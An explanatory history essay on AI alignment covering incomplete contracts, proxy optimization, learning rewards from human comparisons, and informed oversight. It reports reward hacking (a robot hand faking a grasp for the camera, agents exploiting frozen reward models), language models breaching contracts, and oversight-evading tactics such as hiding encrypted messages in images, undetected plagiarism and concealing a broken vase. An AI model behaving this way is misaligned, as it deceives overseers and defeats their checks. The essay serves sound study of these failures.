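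This distinction let them apply economics to ordinary software without forecasting superintelligence. It also shows how firmly they held the assumption of those years, taken from Omohundro, that a system's stated reward determines its goal. If training can give a system some other goal, the system is more like an employee than they supposed.

### Paying for the part that can be measured

In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed that a principal may do better by rewarding a measurable task less than they could. In their example, a teacher whose pay depends on test scores neglects creative problem-solving, which is harder to measure. Holmström later shared the prize described in the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Oliver Hart and Bengt Holmström* (2016).

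Suppose a teacher has 25 hours a week and spends t hours on test preparation and c on creative work. Pupils gain √t from the first and √c from the second, but the school can measure only √t. The teacher cares about both, and divides the hours to maximize

(3 + b)√t + 4√c,

where b is a bonus for each point of measured gain.

| Bonus b | Hours on tests | Measured gain | Unmeasured gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
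| 0 | 9 | 3.00 | 4.00 | 7.00 |
| 1 | 12.5 | 3.54 | 3.54 | 7.07 |
| 9 | 22.5 | 4.74 | 1.58 | 6.32 |
| 37 | 24.8 | 4.98 | 0.50 | 5.47 |

A small bonus helps slightly, because this teacher would otherwise spend a little too much time on creative work. Larger bonuses keep raising test results but lower the total, and a bonus of 9 leaves the pupils worse off than a fixed salary would.

A robot has no such interest in the pupils. Without the 3 and the 4 in the formula, it would maximize b√t and spend all 25 hours on tests for any positive b. Weakening the reward for a measurable task therefore helps only if the robot also receives some reward for the unmeasured one. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's self-driving car meets this condition. Its designers can reward speed fairly reliably, but their rewards for accommodating other drivers are unreliable. They may need to weaken the reward for speed so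 that these other rewards have an effect.

Another result concerns property rights. When a contract can't cover everything, the owner decides the remaining cases, so joint profit is highest if the owner is the party whose decisions there matter most. Sometimes that means selling the firm to the agent. The equivalent for an AI system is a reward based on the wider results of its work. A social network could reward its photo-tagging system for ad revenue, the number of users and the absence of bad publicity, as well as for correct tags. Google's system had tagged Black people as gorillas, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield thought this had probably hurt the company on all such measures.

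Broader measures, such as a network's revenue, would penalize some offenses that nobody had listed. But they are still proxies, since a network can earn more from material its users regret seeing. They also make learning harder, because one bad tag among millions barely changes revenue.

For strongly strategic systems, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield offered ideas that they called speculative:

- An employee has less reason to study a problem if a well-informed boss is likely to overrule them, so a boss can gain by staying uninformed. With an AI system, this conflicts with the need for people to know enough to use an off switch well.
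- Intervention costs a misaligned robot more, by its own reward, than an aligned one. Willingness to ask for human input might therefore be a sign of alignment, but a robot could fake it by asking only about matters on which it already agrees with people.
- A powerful system might have to be "bought out" before it accepted a new reward. The original reward would affect the price, so designers should plan for the change from the start.

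### The vase and the implied term

In an example from *Concrete Problems*, a robot learns to carry boxes across an empty room, and later a vase appears in its path. The robot earns reward only for moving boxes, so it knocks the vase over. A person paid by the box would walk around the vase, even if the contract didn't mention it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield attribute this to the contract's implied terms, the obligations that law and custom add to the written ones. A worker who broke the vase might have to pay for it, or might lose the job or feel ashamed. Both parties know this when they sign, so they are willing to rely on an incomplete agreement.

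They conjectured that any robust solution to alignment would need similar support from outside the reward. They did not propose to program a community's norms into the machine, which they thought as impossible as writing a complete contract. The machine should instead learn to predict how a community would judge an action and treat a predicted judgment of wrongdoing as a cost. In symbols, it might maximize

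written reward − λ · P(the community would judge the action wrongful),

where λ sets how much such a judgment counts. Suppose breaking the vase saves enough time to move three more boxes, each worth 1 point, and λ is 10. In an ordinary office, with a 90 percent chance of disapproval, the expected penalty is 9 and the robot walks around. If the boxes contain equipment for trauma patients and the chance is 5 percent, the penalty is 0.5 and the robot goes straight ahead.

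Learning norms differs from learning one person's preferences, because norms are lasting patterns in how a group behaves. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield saw a precedent in child development. By about age three, children understand that rules can depend on context, and even very young children protest when someone breaks the rules of a game they have just learned.

The lack of bargaining weakens the ideas about buyouts and strategic silence, but it barely affects this proposal, because even a perfectly obliging farmer would have to work out what the buyer wants after a hurricane.

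The lack of sanctions is a more serious problem, because fines, dismissal and a bad reputation have no obvious effect on a robot. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conceded that such penalties are hard to transfer. The internal penalty that replaces them is itself a learned proxy, so an optimizer may find actions that people would condemn but the predictor rates as harmless. And if the robot predicts punishment instead of wrongdoing, it gains by hiding the pieces of the broken vase.

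Norms also conflict. In one of the paper's variations, the vase is sacred, and the patients who need the equipment believe that breaking it will anger the gods and slow their recovery. A robot that perfectly predicted every community's judgment would still need a rule for choosing between communities that disagree. People take such cases to courts, whose authority the parties accept even when they dislike the result.

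### What happens to the features left out

The contract analogy suggests that every objective will omit something, but not how much harm the omission does. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) worked out when such omissions make optimization harmful. In their model, a person values L attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. The attributes compete for limited resources, so only some combinations are feasible. The robot's proxy includes fewer than L attributes, and the robot increases the proxy step by step toward its highest possible value.

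If the robot settles in a final state, every attribute the proxy omits is at its minimum there, because otherwise the robot could lower that attribute further and use the freed resources to raise the proxy. The main theorem gives the condition for unlimited harm. Suppose that for every level of utility u, the feasible states worth at least u form a closed and bounded set. Then optimizing any incomplete proxy eventually pushes utility down to any chosen level, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. If the condition fails, a robot can fully optimize some incomplete proxy without causing unlimited harm.

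Russell's plot of land, with a share w for factories and a share f for forest, meets the condition. The attributes are x = log w and y = log f, and utility is x + y. Neither attribute can exceed 0, so in any state with utility of at least −10, both lie between −10 and 0, and the set of such states is bounded. A robot that maximizes x alone drives y down without limit. If the only constraint were x + y ≤ 1, the robot could raise x forever while lowering y by the same amount, and utility would stay at 1. The harm requires tradeoffs that get worse as they continue, for instance because each further gain is worth less.

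Their illustration is a recommendation system with four attributes: ad revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the community's well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. Suppose the system starts at 1, 1, 7 and 7, for a utility of 16, and its proxy is revenue plus engagement. As it shifts resources toward these two, utility rises to 20 when all four attributes equal 5. If it continues until the other two reach zero, revenue and engagement are about 7.1 each and utility falls to 14.1, below where it started, though the designers would have seen the proxy rise the whole time.

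The theorem describes a robot that optimizes a fixed proxy to the limit, and does not establish how quickly the harm occurs. Marklund and colleagues objected that it remained unclear whether such scenarios are easy to avoid. One of the two ways Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggested to avoid them is for the robot to leave every unmentioned attribute unchanged, so that any gain in a suitable proxy is a real gain. But the robot would then have to protect attributes that nobody has listed, which is the difficulty with side-effect penalties.

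Designers can instead update the proxy regularly so that it always contains the attributes that matter most at the moment. In the recommendation example, a small amount of resources initially adds seven times as much utility when it goes to revenue or engagement as when it goes to diversity or well-being. The original proxy therefore works well until all four attributes equal 5, when the designers should stop the system. This mathematical version of planned renegotiation works only if the robot wastes nothing, changes the world slowly enough for people to react, and lets them replace its objective. If the robot may waste resources, the only safe choice in the worst case is to switch it off immediately.

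### Contracts for language models

Stanczak, Meade and colleagues, including Gillian Hadfield, applied the contract analogy to language models in *Societal Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025). They treat the developer or user as the principal, and the model's action together with its reward function as the contract. The contract is incomplete because the reward reflects human judgments of a limited set of answers. For example, a model may learn to write long answers because they score well even when they don't help. In this account, a model "accepts" the contract if training leads it to produce the desired output and "rejects" it otherwise. This stretches the analogy, because a model in training has no alternative contract to choose.

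Stanczak and colleagues draw their remedies from several institutions. Knowledge of social norms would keep a model from recommending a bar where alcohol is forbidden. Welfare economics offers ways to combine conflicting preferences, though they warn that a rule against making anyone worse off can protect a majority's advantage. From contract law and politics they take the idea of written principles that a model uses to criticize and revise its own answers. They deliberately left out technical details, so the proposals remain a research program. They also warn that trying to complete the contract can distract from the question of who writes it, and they want the people affected to take part. Participation provides a procedure for dealing with conflicts between norms, which predicting the norms does not.

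In *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) propose that AI systems follow legal rules, use legal methods to interpret ambiguous instructions, and take on duties modeled on those of human agents. An assistant that handles money, for instance, would stay within its authority, avoid conflicts of interest and ask when its instructions are unclear. Kolt and colleagues regard law as a minimum, because it doesn't address many moral questions and some laws are unjust. Lawmakers also expected imperfect enforcement, so a car that never broke the speed limit, even in a medical emergency, could do harm. And a system might engage in specification gaming by obeying the letter of a law while defeating its purpose.

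Other recent work takes the idea of a contract more literally. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) calls the 2018 paper mostly a conceptual framework, and treats the choice of reward as an optimization problem for the principal. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes governing companies' AI agents through contracts, so that good behavior would not depend on an agent's benevolence or preferences.

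*Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) suggests that a contract alone is not enough. Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol negotiated catering contracts in a simulation where food could spoil and deliveries could go missing. The models reached agreement in 159 of 162 negotiations, but left out clauses for such events unless the researchers encouraged them to include some.

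The researchers then had the models carry out ready-made contracts with partners that honored them. The models broke the contract in 16 to 90 percent of games, depending on the model and its role. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest rate when it played the customer, typically withholding the final payment after all the goods had arrived. Breaches remained common even when the contracts were easy to fulfill, so difficulty doesn't explain them.

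The researchers instructed the models to maximize their own utility, and the simulation had no court, so breaking the contract often served the written objective. When the researchers told the models not to break it first, or gave them incentives such as repeated dealings with the same partner, the breach rate fell to between 2.8 and 13.1 percent, often with a substantial loss of utility.

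## Learning the reward from human judgments, 2017 to 2018

Contracts and reward functions both require somebody to state the goal in advance. But people can often recognize good behavior that they couldn't describe precisely, such as a clean backflip. In June 2017 Christiano, Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, which described a way to train agents on such judgments alone. They had people compare pairs of short video clips, trained a neural network to predict the choices, and used its predictions as the reward. Earlier researchers had tried similar methods on much simpler tasks.

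### From choices to a reward

A person can't rate everything an agent does, because agents need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. The method therefore learns a reward model from a small sample of judgments. Three processes run at the same time:

- The agent acts in its environment and learns, by ordinary reinforcement learning, to increase the reward that the reward model predicts.
- The program picks pairs of clips from the agent's behavior, each 1 to 2 seconds long. A person chooses the better clip, declares a tie or answers "can't tell", in which case the program discards the pair.
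- The program adjusts the reward model to fit the choices collected so far.

As the agent improves, it produces new behavior for people to compare, and their choices in turn correct the reward model.

Fitting the model requires a rule that connects rewards with choices. Christiano and colleagues used the Bradley–Terry model, which resembles the rating system for chess players. If R_A and R_B are the total rewards that the reward model predicts for clips A and B, the probability that a person chooses A is

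P(A) = exp(R_A) / (exp(R_A) + exp(R_B)).

Suppose the model predicts 3 for clip A and 1 for clip B. Then P(A) = 1 / (1 + e⁻²), or about 0.88. The probability depends only on the difference, so predictions of 103 and 101 would give the same result. Training minimizes the sum of −log P over the choices people made. This comparison adds 0.13 to the sum if the person chooses A and 2.13 if the person chooses B. An unexpected choice changes the model much more than an expected one.

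Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10 percent of the time, which lowers the predicted probability from 0.88 to 0.84. Without this assumption, a reward difference of 10 would imply that people choose the worse clip only once in 22,000 comparisons, and a single mistake could badly distort the model. The formula still assumes that people choose the better clip more often than the worse one. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument implies that no number of comparisons could confirm this.

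### Robots, Atari games and a backflip

Christiano and colleagues tested the method on tasks that already had a reward, which they hid from the agent. In the Atari games, they also blacked out the displayed score. For comparison, they ran versions in which a program chose between the clips, always preferring the one with the higher true reward.

On eight simulated robot tasks, agents trained on 700 comparisons nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning with the true reward. Human choices ranged from half as efficient as the program's to equally efficient, except on one task, where they worked better. With 1,400 of the program's choices, the agents did slightly better than with the true reward, perhaps because the learned reward was also higher for behavior that usually leads to success.

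The seven Atari games were harder. With 5,500 human comparisons per game, the agents learned a good deal in most of them, but in Q\*bert they never got past the first level. In Enduro, a driving game, human feedback worked better than the game's own score. An agent that drives at random rarely passes another car, so it seldom earns points, but the human judges favored any progress toward passing one.

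Human feedback covered less than 1 percent of the agents' experience. Each comparison took a person 3 to 5 seconds, and a run needed 30 minutes to 5 hours of human time. For an Atari game, Christiano and colleagues estimated that computing cost about $25 and 5,000 comparisons cost about $36 at the US minimum wage.

These tests showed that people could communicate a known goal, which is easier than finding out what they want. The contractors who made most of the comparisons had written instructions, so somebody had still specified the objective, though in English instead of code. For example, the instructions for a one-legged robot called Hopper told them to prefer the clip in which its center moved farther to the right, and to break near-ties by height.

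The backflip is a better example of a goal that is hard to write down. One of the researchers used about 900 comparisons, made in less than an hour, to teach Hopper to do backflips and land upright. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that writing a reward by hand took its researchers two hours and produced a much less elegant flip. The researchers also taught a simulated robot to move forward on one leg and an Enduro car to keep level with the other cars instead of passing them.

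### Endless volleys and a false grasp

Christiano and colleagues also tried collecting all the comparisons at the start and then training the agent without further feedback. In Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but didn't try to score, so it played extremely long, repetitive volleys.

Early comparisons show only the play of an unskilled agent, so they teach the reward model little about skilled play. In *Learning through human feedback*, Leike, Martic and Legg (2017) explained that the model must then extrapolate rewards to situations nobody has judged, and sometimes overestimates them. The agent seeks out the situations with overestimated rewards. Gao and colleagues later measured the same kind of failure in language models. The remedy in 2017 was to keep asking people for comparisons throughout training, so that somebody would see this behavior and reject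 it.

That remedy doesn't help when the human evaluators are mistaken. In another task, a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp an object. Instead, it learned to move into the camera's line of sight, which looked like a grasp on video, and the evaluators approved. The reward model had correctly learned their preferences, so further comparisons from the same camera would have reinforced the error.

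Some of the hand's movements happened to look like a grasp, people preferred those clips, and training made such movements more common, all without the hand planning to deceive anyone. The researchers solved this particular problem by adding thick white lines to the scene so that people could judge depth. They could do this because they had noticed the problem. On a task where they couldn't tell real success from apparent success, they would not have known that anything needed fixing.

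People's judgments also leave out whatever a clip doesn't show. The standard rewards for the simulated robots penalize large forces in the joints, but Christiano and colleagues removed this penalty because a person watching a video can't see those forces. That was reasonable for a simulation, but the owner of a real robot might care a great deal about worn-out joints.

### Demonstrations and frozen reward models

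Comparisons are of little use if the agent never does anything worth preferring. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, two Atari games that require long exploration, agents made no progress from comparisons alone. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), Ibarz, Leike and colleagues therefore added recordings of an expert player. Their agent first learned to imitate the expert, then improved with up to 6,800 comparisons.

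With only about 1,000 comparisons, this combination beat pure imitation in seven of nine games. It also reached superhuman scores in Pong and Enduro, which imitation alone could not do. Adding the recordings typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance.

In most of these experiments a program made the comparisons from the true game score, so Ibarz and colleagues could check the reward model against that score. They took the reward model from the most successful run of each game, froze it, and trained a new agent on it from scratch. The new agent did not do significantly better in any game, although a finished reward model should have made the game easier to learn. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye it did much worse. Its predicted reward rose sharply while its actual score collapsed, because it had found behavior that the model rated far too highly.

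When feedback continued during training, comparisons could correct such errors as soon as the exploit became common. Ibarz and colleagues found lasting exploitation only when the reward model was frozen, although scores sometimes dropped temporarily in ordinary training too. They concluded that a person who keeps giving feedback can effectively prevent reward hacking in Atari games. This is good evidence about mistakes in the learned reward but much weaker evidence about mistakes in human judgment, because a program that reads the true score can't be fooled the way the people watching the robot hand were.

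Human contractors did clearly worse than the program in three games. In Montezuma's Revenge they penalized the character's deaths, which the game does not, and the agent became passive. In Pong and Breakout they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent sometimes gained by dropping the ball to get an easy hit when play restarted. The contractors also preferred clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a promising direction, but this trapped it in repeating behavior that led nowhere. Each of these preferences makes sense given that the contractors saw, and were supposed to judge, only clips of less than two seconds.

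Comparisons also show which of two clips is better but not by how much. A person comparing rewards of 10 and 11 gives the same answer as one comparing 10 and 100. In Seaquest, a submarine game, the agent never learned to surface for air, partly because the comparisons didn't show how many more points the game gave for bringing divers to the surface than for shooting enemies.

### An agenda built on reward modeling

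In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (November 2018), Jan Leike and five coauthors, nearly all at DeepMind, proposed this approach as a general route to alignment. They considered a single agent serving a single user, and left open whose preferences an agent should follow when people disagree.

Their proposal separates learning what to do from learning how to do it. The user's feedback trains the reward model, and reinforcement learning finds behavior that the model rates highly. A user can therefore train an agent to do things the user can't do, and developers can replace the agent with a more capable one without collecting all the feedback again. Leike's group thought assistance games were less practical because a designer would have to specify the robot's initial beliefs about what people want, which the group saw as another form of the problem of specifying the objective.

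The agenda rests on two assumptions. The first is that a machine can learn a user's intentions accurately enough. Most people can learn what others want, and neural networks had already learned other fuzzy concepts, such as the visual difference between cats and dogs. The second is that, for many tasks, judging a result is easier than producing it. This fails for yes-or-no questions, where checking an answer can be as hard as finding it, but Leike's group thought it would usually hold if the agent also had to explain its answer. For results that people can't judge unaided, the group proposed recursive reward modeling, in which previously trained agents help with the evaluation.

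"Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling" (2018) aims to solve every specification problem, including side effects and resistance to shutdown, with one method. It argues that a correct reward must exist whenever acceptable behavior is possible, since a reward could be defined that rewards only acceptable behavior. This is true but doesn't help anyone find that reward, so the paper also discusses five challenges and ten possible ways to address them.

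| Challenge | What could go wrong | Some proposed remedies |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of feedback | People can't judge enough examples to teach a complex goal | Use existing films and text; ask about the cases where the model is least certain |
| Feedback distribution | The reward model misjudges situations that nobody has rated | Keep collecting feedback; let users give instructions in ordinary language |
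| Reward hacking | The agent exploits errors in the reward model or interferes with it | Keep collecting feedback; train other agents to search for loopholes |
| Unacceptable outcomes | A single mistake is too costly, such as an email an assistant should never send | Get judgments on hypothetical cases; block certain actions |
| Reward-result gap | The agent behaves badly although its reward is correct | Adversarial training; uncertainty estimates; better built-in assumptions |

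Leike's group estimated that one remedy, annotating every film longer than 40 minutes in the Internet Movie Database, would cost about $50 million. Another remedy is to block an action instead of penalizing it. Blocking can be safer because a penalty of 100 doesn't deter an agent that expects to gain 150 afterward.

They divided reward hacking into gaming, where the agent finds behavior that the reward model overrates, and tampering, where it interferes with the process that computes the reward. A better reward model can prevent gaming, but preventing tampering requires secure software and hardware. They described gaming as "possibly the greatest weakness of reward modeling" and an open question in practice.

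### When the reward is right and the agent is not

The reward-result gap is the difference between the reward model and the reward that the agent's behavior seems to maximize. The gridworld agents that ran into the lava when the bridge moved showed this gap, because their reward was correct.

This definition is broad enough to include an agent that learned a different goal despite being trained on a correct reward. But Leike's group listed other causes, such as too little exploration, badly scaled rewards, stalled training, and changed or hostile surroundings. They discussed the three remedies in the last row of the table mainly as ways to improve the reward model, and a better reward model would do little for an agent that pursues something else. Among specification problems, they also mentioned that an agent might create unaligned subagents, citing a 2016 essay, "Optimization daemons".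 They treated this as a bad incentive that the right reward would remove.

Elsewhere in the paper, they wrote that if people understand the reward function, "we know what the agent is optimizing for". The reward-result gap is a reason to doubt this, because the reward function shows only what training encourages.

Rohin Shah questioned the separation for other reasons in the Alignment Newsletter that month. He thought a stated objective would probably be easier to inspect than learned behavior, but noted that rewards learned by related methods often fail to carry over to new situations. He also disliked committing to reward functions at all, because people find them unintuitive. He suspected that nobody should want an agent that understands ordinary language to translate instructions into a reward and maximize it.

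Leike's group offered several ways to decide whether to trust a trained agent. Developers could test the reward model on judgments left out of its training, and test the agent in specially designed environments. They could divide the agent into a part that writes a readable plan and a part that carries it out, so that a person could approve the plan first. Researchers could also try to explain what the networks compute, prove that they have certain properties, or develop learning methods with mathematical guarantees. But a proof is only as useful as the specification it refers to, and a model might have to learn that specification too. The group also acknowledged a "dire lack" of guarantees for the popular kinds of neural network.

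The Atari experiments show one limit of such tests. A good match on familiar behavior doesn't show how a reward model will rate behavior that no agent has tried yet. In Hero, the learned reward matched the true score well over long stretches of a trained agent's play, but when Ibarz and colleagues froze a reward model for the game and trained a new agent on it, the new agent exploited it.

### From writing errors to errors of learning and judgment

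When a designer writes a reward by hand, any mistake is in the code, where someone can look for it. Nobody writes down the objective of a reward model, and the mistakes can instead be in the human judgments or in what the model learned from them. Ibarz and colleagues listed four possible causes of poor performance, and collecting more comparisons of the same kind affects them differently.

| Cause | Example | Effect of more comparisons |
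|---|---|---|
| The model has not learned what people prefer | Endless volleys in Pong | Helps, if they include the new behavior |
| People make random slips | 5 to 10 percent of the human labels in Atari | Helps, because slips average out |
| People prefer the wrong thing | The robot hand; hitting the ball instead of scoring | Strengthens the error |
| The agent fails to maximize the learned reward | Too little exploration | Does little |

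Reward modeling improved on hand-written rewards because people can correct a reward model's errors while training continues. But these corrections depend on people recognizing bad results, which becomes less likely as agents take on work their users can't follow.

### Reward models in 2026

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the use of this method in language models from experiments in 2019 and 2020 to InstructGPT, which OpenAI trained in 2022 to follow instructions. OpenAI first trained InstructGPT on answers that people had written. It then trained a reward model on human comparisons and used reinforcement learning to raise the scores that the reward model gave InstructGPT's answers. This became the standard method for training chatbots.

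Since early 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, developers have relied more on verifiable rewards, which come from automatic checks. The lecture *The Rise of Reasoning Models* gives the example of asking for the sum of all primes below 20 and rewarding only the answer 77. In Interconnects' *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers*, a conversation from June 2026, Nathan Lambert said that reward models still exist but are no longer the main target of reinforcement learning. But Lambert notes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that reasoning models still go through a lot of training on human feedback.

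For the many tasks whose answers a program can't check, developers increasingly use rubrics, lists of explicit criteria that a language model applies to each answer. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) finds such criteria in the training of Kimi K2, GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4. DeepSeek writes in its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), that it no longer uses conventional reward models trained on large numbers of human judgments. Instead, the model being trained judges answers itself, and reinforcement learning improves both its answers and its judging. DeepSeek reports that this gives robust scores with few human annotations, but a model that judges its own answers may overlook its own mistakes.

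Reward learning still has the weaknesses it had in 2017. *C2* (2026) reports that reward models that output a single score are sensitive to superficial features, and that most rubric methods assume the rubric is right. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) adds that rubrics make training depend heavily on the quality of the judge. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports that reward hacking still gets worse as a model's answers move away from those the reward model learned from. One current remedy, described in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), is to train the agent and the reward model together, much as Christiano and colleagues did.

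Developers who train models with verifiable rewards have partly returned to writing the objective themselves. A set of programming tests is a proxy reward, and a model can game it, as GenProg did when it passed its sorting tests by returning an empty list.

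## Judging an agent that knows more than its overseer, 2016 to 2018

Reward modeling works only if people can tell good results from bad ones. In March 2016 Paul Christiano, who led the work on learning rewards from comparisons the following year, described how people can fail to do this even when they are more capable than the agent. An agent asked to produce original art might copy a painting that its overseer has never seen and earn the reward for original work. Christiano called this the informed oversight problem. The agent knows a fact about its action that the overseer doesn't, and the action's value depends on that fact.

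### What a smarter overseer can miss

A wiki entry from the same month, by jessicat (2016), *Informed oversight*, states the problem in symbols. An agent A produces an action y, and an overseer B, who may be smarter than A, gives it the reward B(y). What the overseer really wants is a high U(y), the action's true value. Training on B(y) has the same effect as training on U(y) only if B(y) is an "efficient" estimate relative to A, meaning that A can't predict where the estimate is wrong. If K stands for everything the agent knows, then roughly

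E[U(y) | K] = B(y)

has to hold for every action the agent might choose.

Suppose the agent can paint a mediocre original worth 6, or copy a fine but obscure painting. A fine painting is worth 10 if it is original and 0 if it is a copy. The overseer can't tell originals from copies, but knows that one fine painting in ten is a copy, so it gives any fine painting a reward of 0.9 × 10 = 9. This is right on average over all fine paintings. But the agent knows when it is copying, and the reward for a copy is 9 points too high, so the agent gets 9 for copying and only 6 for painting an original. If copying becomes more common, the overseer can lower the reward for every fine painting, but then an agent that paints a fine original gets too little.

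Greater intelligence doesn't always enable an overseer to judge an agent's work. MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* (2017), a talk on the institute's agenda, points out that detecting plagiarism often means searching far more texts than the plagiarist used. One of jessicat's examples doesn't depend on missing source texts. The agent solves a Sudoku puzzle and hands over part of the grid, which is valuable if it belongs to some complete solution. The overseer can find other solutions, but most of them won't match the agent's part, so they don't show whether that part belongs to a solution.

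The Sudoku agent could prove that its answer is good by showing the rest of its grid, but some good answers can't be proved this way. A one-way function turns any input into a string of digits, and nobody knows a practical way to work back from the string to the input. Suppose the overseer wants a string that did not come from a certain kind of input. An agent that picks its string at random has almost certainly complied, but it can't prove that no forbidden input would give the same string. A comment on Arbital's *Informed oversight*, another copy of the entry, explains that a short proof can show that the Sudoku answer is good, whereas here a short proof can only show that an answer is bad, and the agent that knows this proof has no reason to reveal it. The overseer therefore needs some way to elicit arguments against an action.

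In scalable oversight, by contrast, the overseer lacks only the resources to evaluate everything. An inspector who has time to visit 100 of 1,000 cleaned offices could solve the problem by visiting them all. But an overseer who examined all 1,000 strings would know no more about where they came from, so semi-supervised reinforcement learning, which relies on a few trustworthy evaluations, doesn't help here.

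### An action and a report

MIRI's summer 2016 agenda listed informed oversight as one of its eight problems. Taylor and colleagues distinguished it from scalable oversight in the same way, as a problem where the system is complex and may be deceptive but feedback isn't necessarily expensive. Their main example is a system trained to write original novels, which could plagiarize successfully even if it were much less intelligent than its human overseer. If it rewords an existing novel by a simple scheme, a text search won't find the source, although anyone who compared the two books would notice the copying immediately.

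Taylor and colleagues also describe a system that draws pictures of cats and may be hiding secret messages in them. An image file stores the brightness of each pixel as a binary number. Changing the last digit makes no visible difference, so the system can replace those digits with an encrypted message. Without the recipient's private key, the message looks like the random digits of an innocent picture, and the overseer can't distinguish the two, however intelligent it is. They thought this example less plausible than the novel, but it shows clearly that a lack of intelligence in the overseer isn't always the problem.

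Christiano had suggested training a system to produce a report along with each action. For a novel, the report could list the works the system copied or alluded to. It should give the overseer as much information as possible, even if this lowers the novel's score. Taylor and colleagues did not know what form such reports should take. A format that covers plagiarism and secret messages might miss an offense nobody had considered. They also did not know how to train a system to write both a highly rated novel and an honest report on it. When MIRI presented the agenda, the question came up of whether the report would deserve any more trust than the novel.

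### Paying for explanations

The most direct remedy is for the overseer to read the agent's reasoning. If an agent looks up paintings in an external memory, the overseer can check which ones it consulted. But a neural network may have memorized a painting during training, in which case the evidence is somewhere in its weights. To find it, the overseer would have to understand how the network stores information, and researchers in 2016 had only preliminary tools for that. jessicat wanted a method that didn't depend on the agent's internal design.

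Another idea was to reward the agent for the overseer's rating plus a bonus for an informative explanation. Suppose an original story earns 6 and has little to explain, an undetected copy earns 9, and a copy that the agent admits to earns 1 plus the bonus. With a bonus of 3, the admitted copy earns only 4, so the agent does best by copying silently. With a bonus of 10, the admitted copy earns 11, so the agent plagiarizes to collect the bonus for explaining it. The original story is never the best choice, whatever the size of the bonus, because an undetected copy always earns more.

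William Saunders, in *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations*, proposed rewarding each kind of explanation only once. The overseer rates an action before reading its explanation, but remembers all earlier explanations. The first time the agent copies by some method and explains it, both the copy and the explanation earn a high reward. The second time, the overseer recognizes the method and gives the copy a low rating. Each action is a separate episode, so the agent gains nothing by saving a method for later. This removes the conflict between looking good and explaining well, if each explanation helps the overseer recognize a class of similar actions.

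Saunders listed weaknesses in his own proposal. An agent is hard to train if it can earn each reward only once. It may also learn to deceive before it learns to explain the deception, and until then nobody can tell that anything is wrong. If a deceptive method has no general explanation, the proposal doesn't help at all.

A different proposal accepts that the overseer will rarely catch anything. In *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight*, Saunders makes the punishment inversely proportional to the chance of detection, a principle he takes from the philosopher Jeremy Bentham. Suppose the library has 10,000 books and the overseer compares each essay with ten of them, chosen at random. An essay copied from one book has a 1 in 1,000 chance of detection. If copying earns 9 when it succeeds and −10,000 when it fails, its average reward is

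0.999 × 9 − 0.001 × 10,000 ≈ −1,

so an agent that knows the rules won't copy.

The agent has to understand the penalty in advance, because one that learned only from experience would typically copy hundreds of essays before the first punishment. Large penalties also distort an honest agent's choices if it isn't sure what the library contains. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that an essay on Shakespeare accidentally resembles 50 books the agent hasn't read. If it does, the overseer would find one of them about 5 percent of the time, so the expected loss is about 0.01 × 0.05 × 10,000 = 5 points. For an essay on an obscure blog post, with the same chance of resembling a single book, the expected loss is only 0.1 points. The agent will tend to write about the blog post even if the overseer would much rather read about Shakespeare. The agent also has a reason to prefer offenses that are especially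 hard to detect.

Saunders also outlined a small experiment in *Proposal for an Implementable Toy Model of Informed Oversight*. An agent rewrites data to hide a sensitive variable, such as a person's age, while keeping the data close to the original. The overseer sees the variable's true values for half of the records and tries to predict the rest. The agent gets more reward when the predictions fail, so it could increase its reward by hiding the variable in a form that the overseer overlooks.

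Christiano later wrote that by the end of 2016 informed oversight no longer seemed the most serious problem. By then he was also writing about agents that fail catastrophically in rare situations. His main hope for informed oversight was an overseer who was smarter than the agent and could see some of its reasoning. But people would not improve as agents did, so the overseer would need help that improved along with the agent. In 2018 there were three proposals to have AI systems provide that help.

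### Amplification

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) started from tasks "beyond human scale", such as designing a city's transit system. Nobody can reliably judge such a design at a glance, and seeing how it works out could take ten years per example. The paper's method, iterated amplification, lets a person consult several copies of the agent being trained.

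The person receives a question, breaks it into smaller questions, gets an answer to each from a copy of the agent, and combines the answers. To compare two transit designs, the person might ask which is more useful, which costs more and what could go wrong with each. The agent then learns to give the combined answer directly. This makes it a better assistant, so the next round of combined answers is better. A second network learns to imitate the person's part, because the process needs far more answers than a person could give.

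At first the agent answers at random, so the person does all the work and the agent learns to copy the simplest answers. It can then help the person with slightly harder questions. If each question has five parts and the process goes ten levels deep, the final agent takes the place of a tree of questions with 5¹⁰, or nearly 10 million, at the bottom. Nobody works through the whole tree, because each round of training adds only one level.

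In amplification, the person's values enter through the questions they choose and how they combine the answers, rather than through a reward function that defines success. For example, the person decides how much inconvenience to accept for a cheaper bus route. Amplification also addresses the problem of informed oversight, because the overseer's assistants are copies of the agent and should know what it knows. But the assistants have to report what they know when asked, and a person who never thinks to ask whether a painting was copied may not find out.

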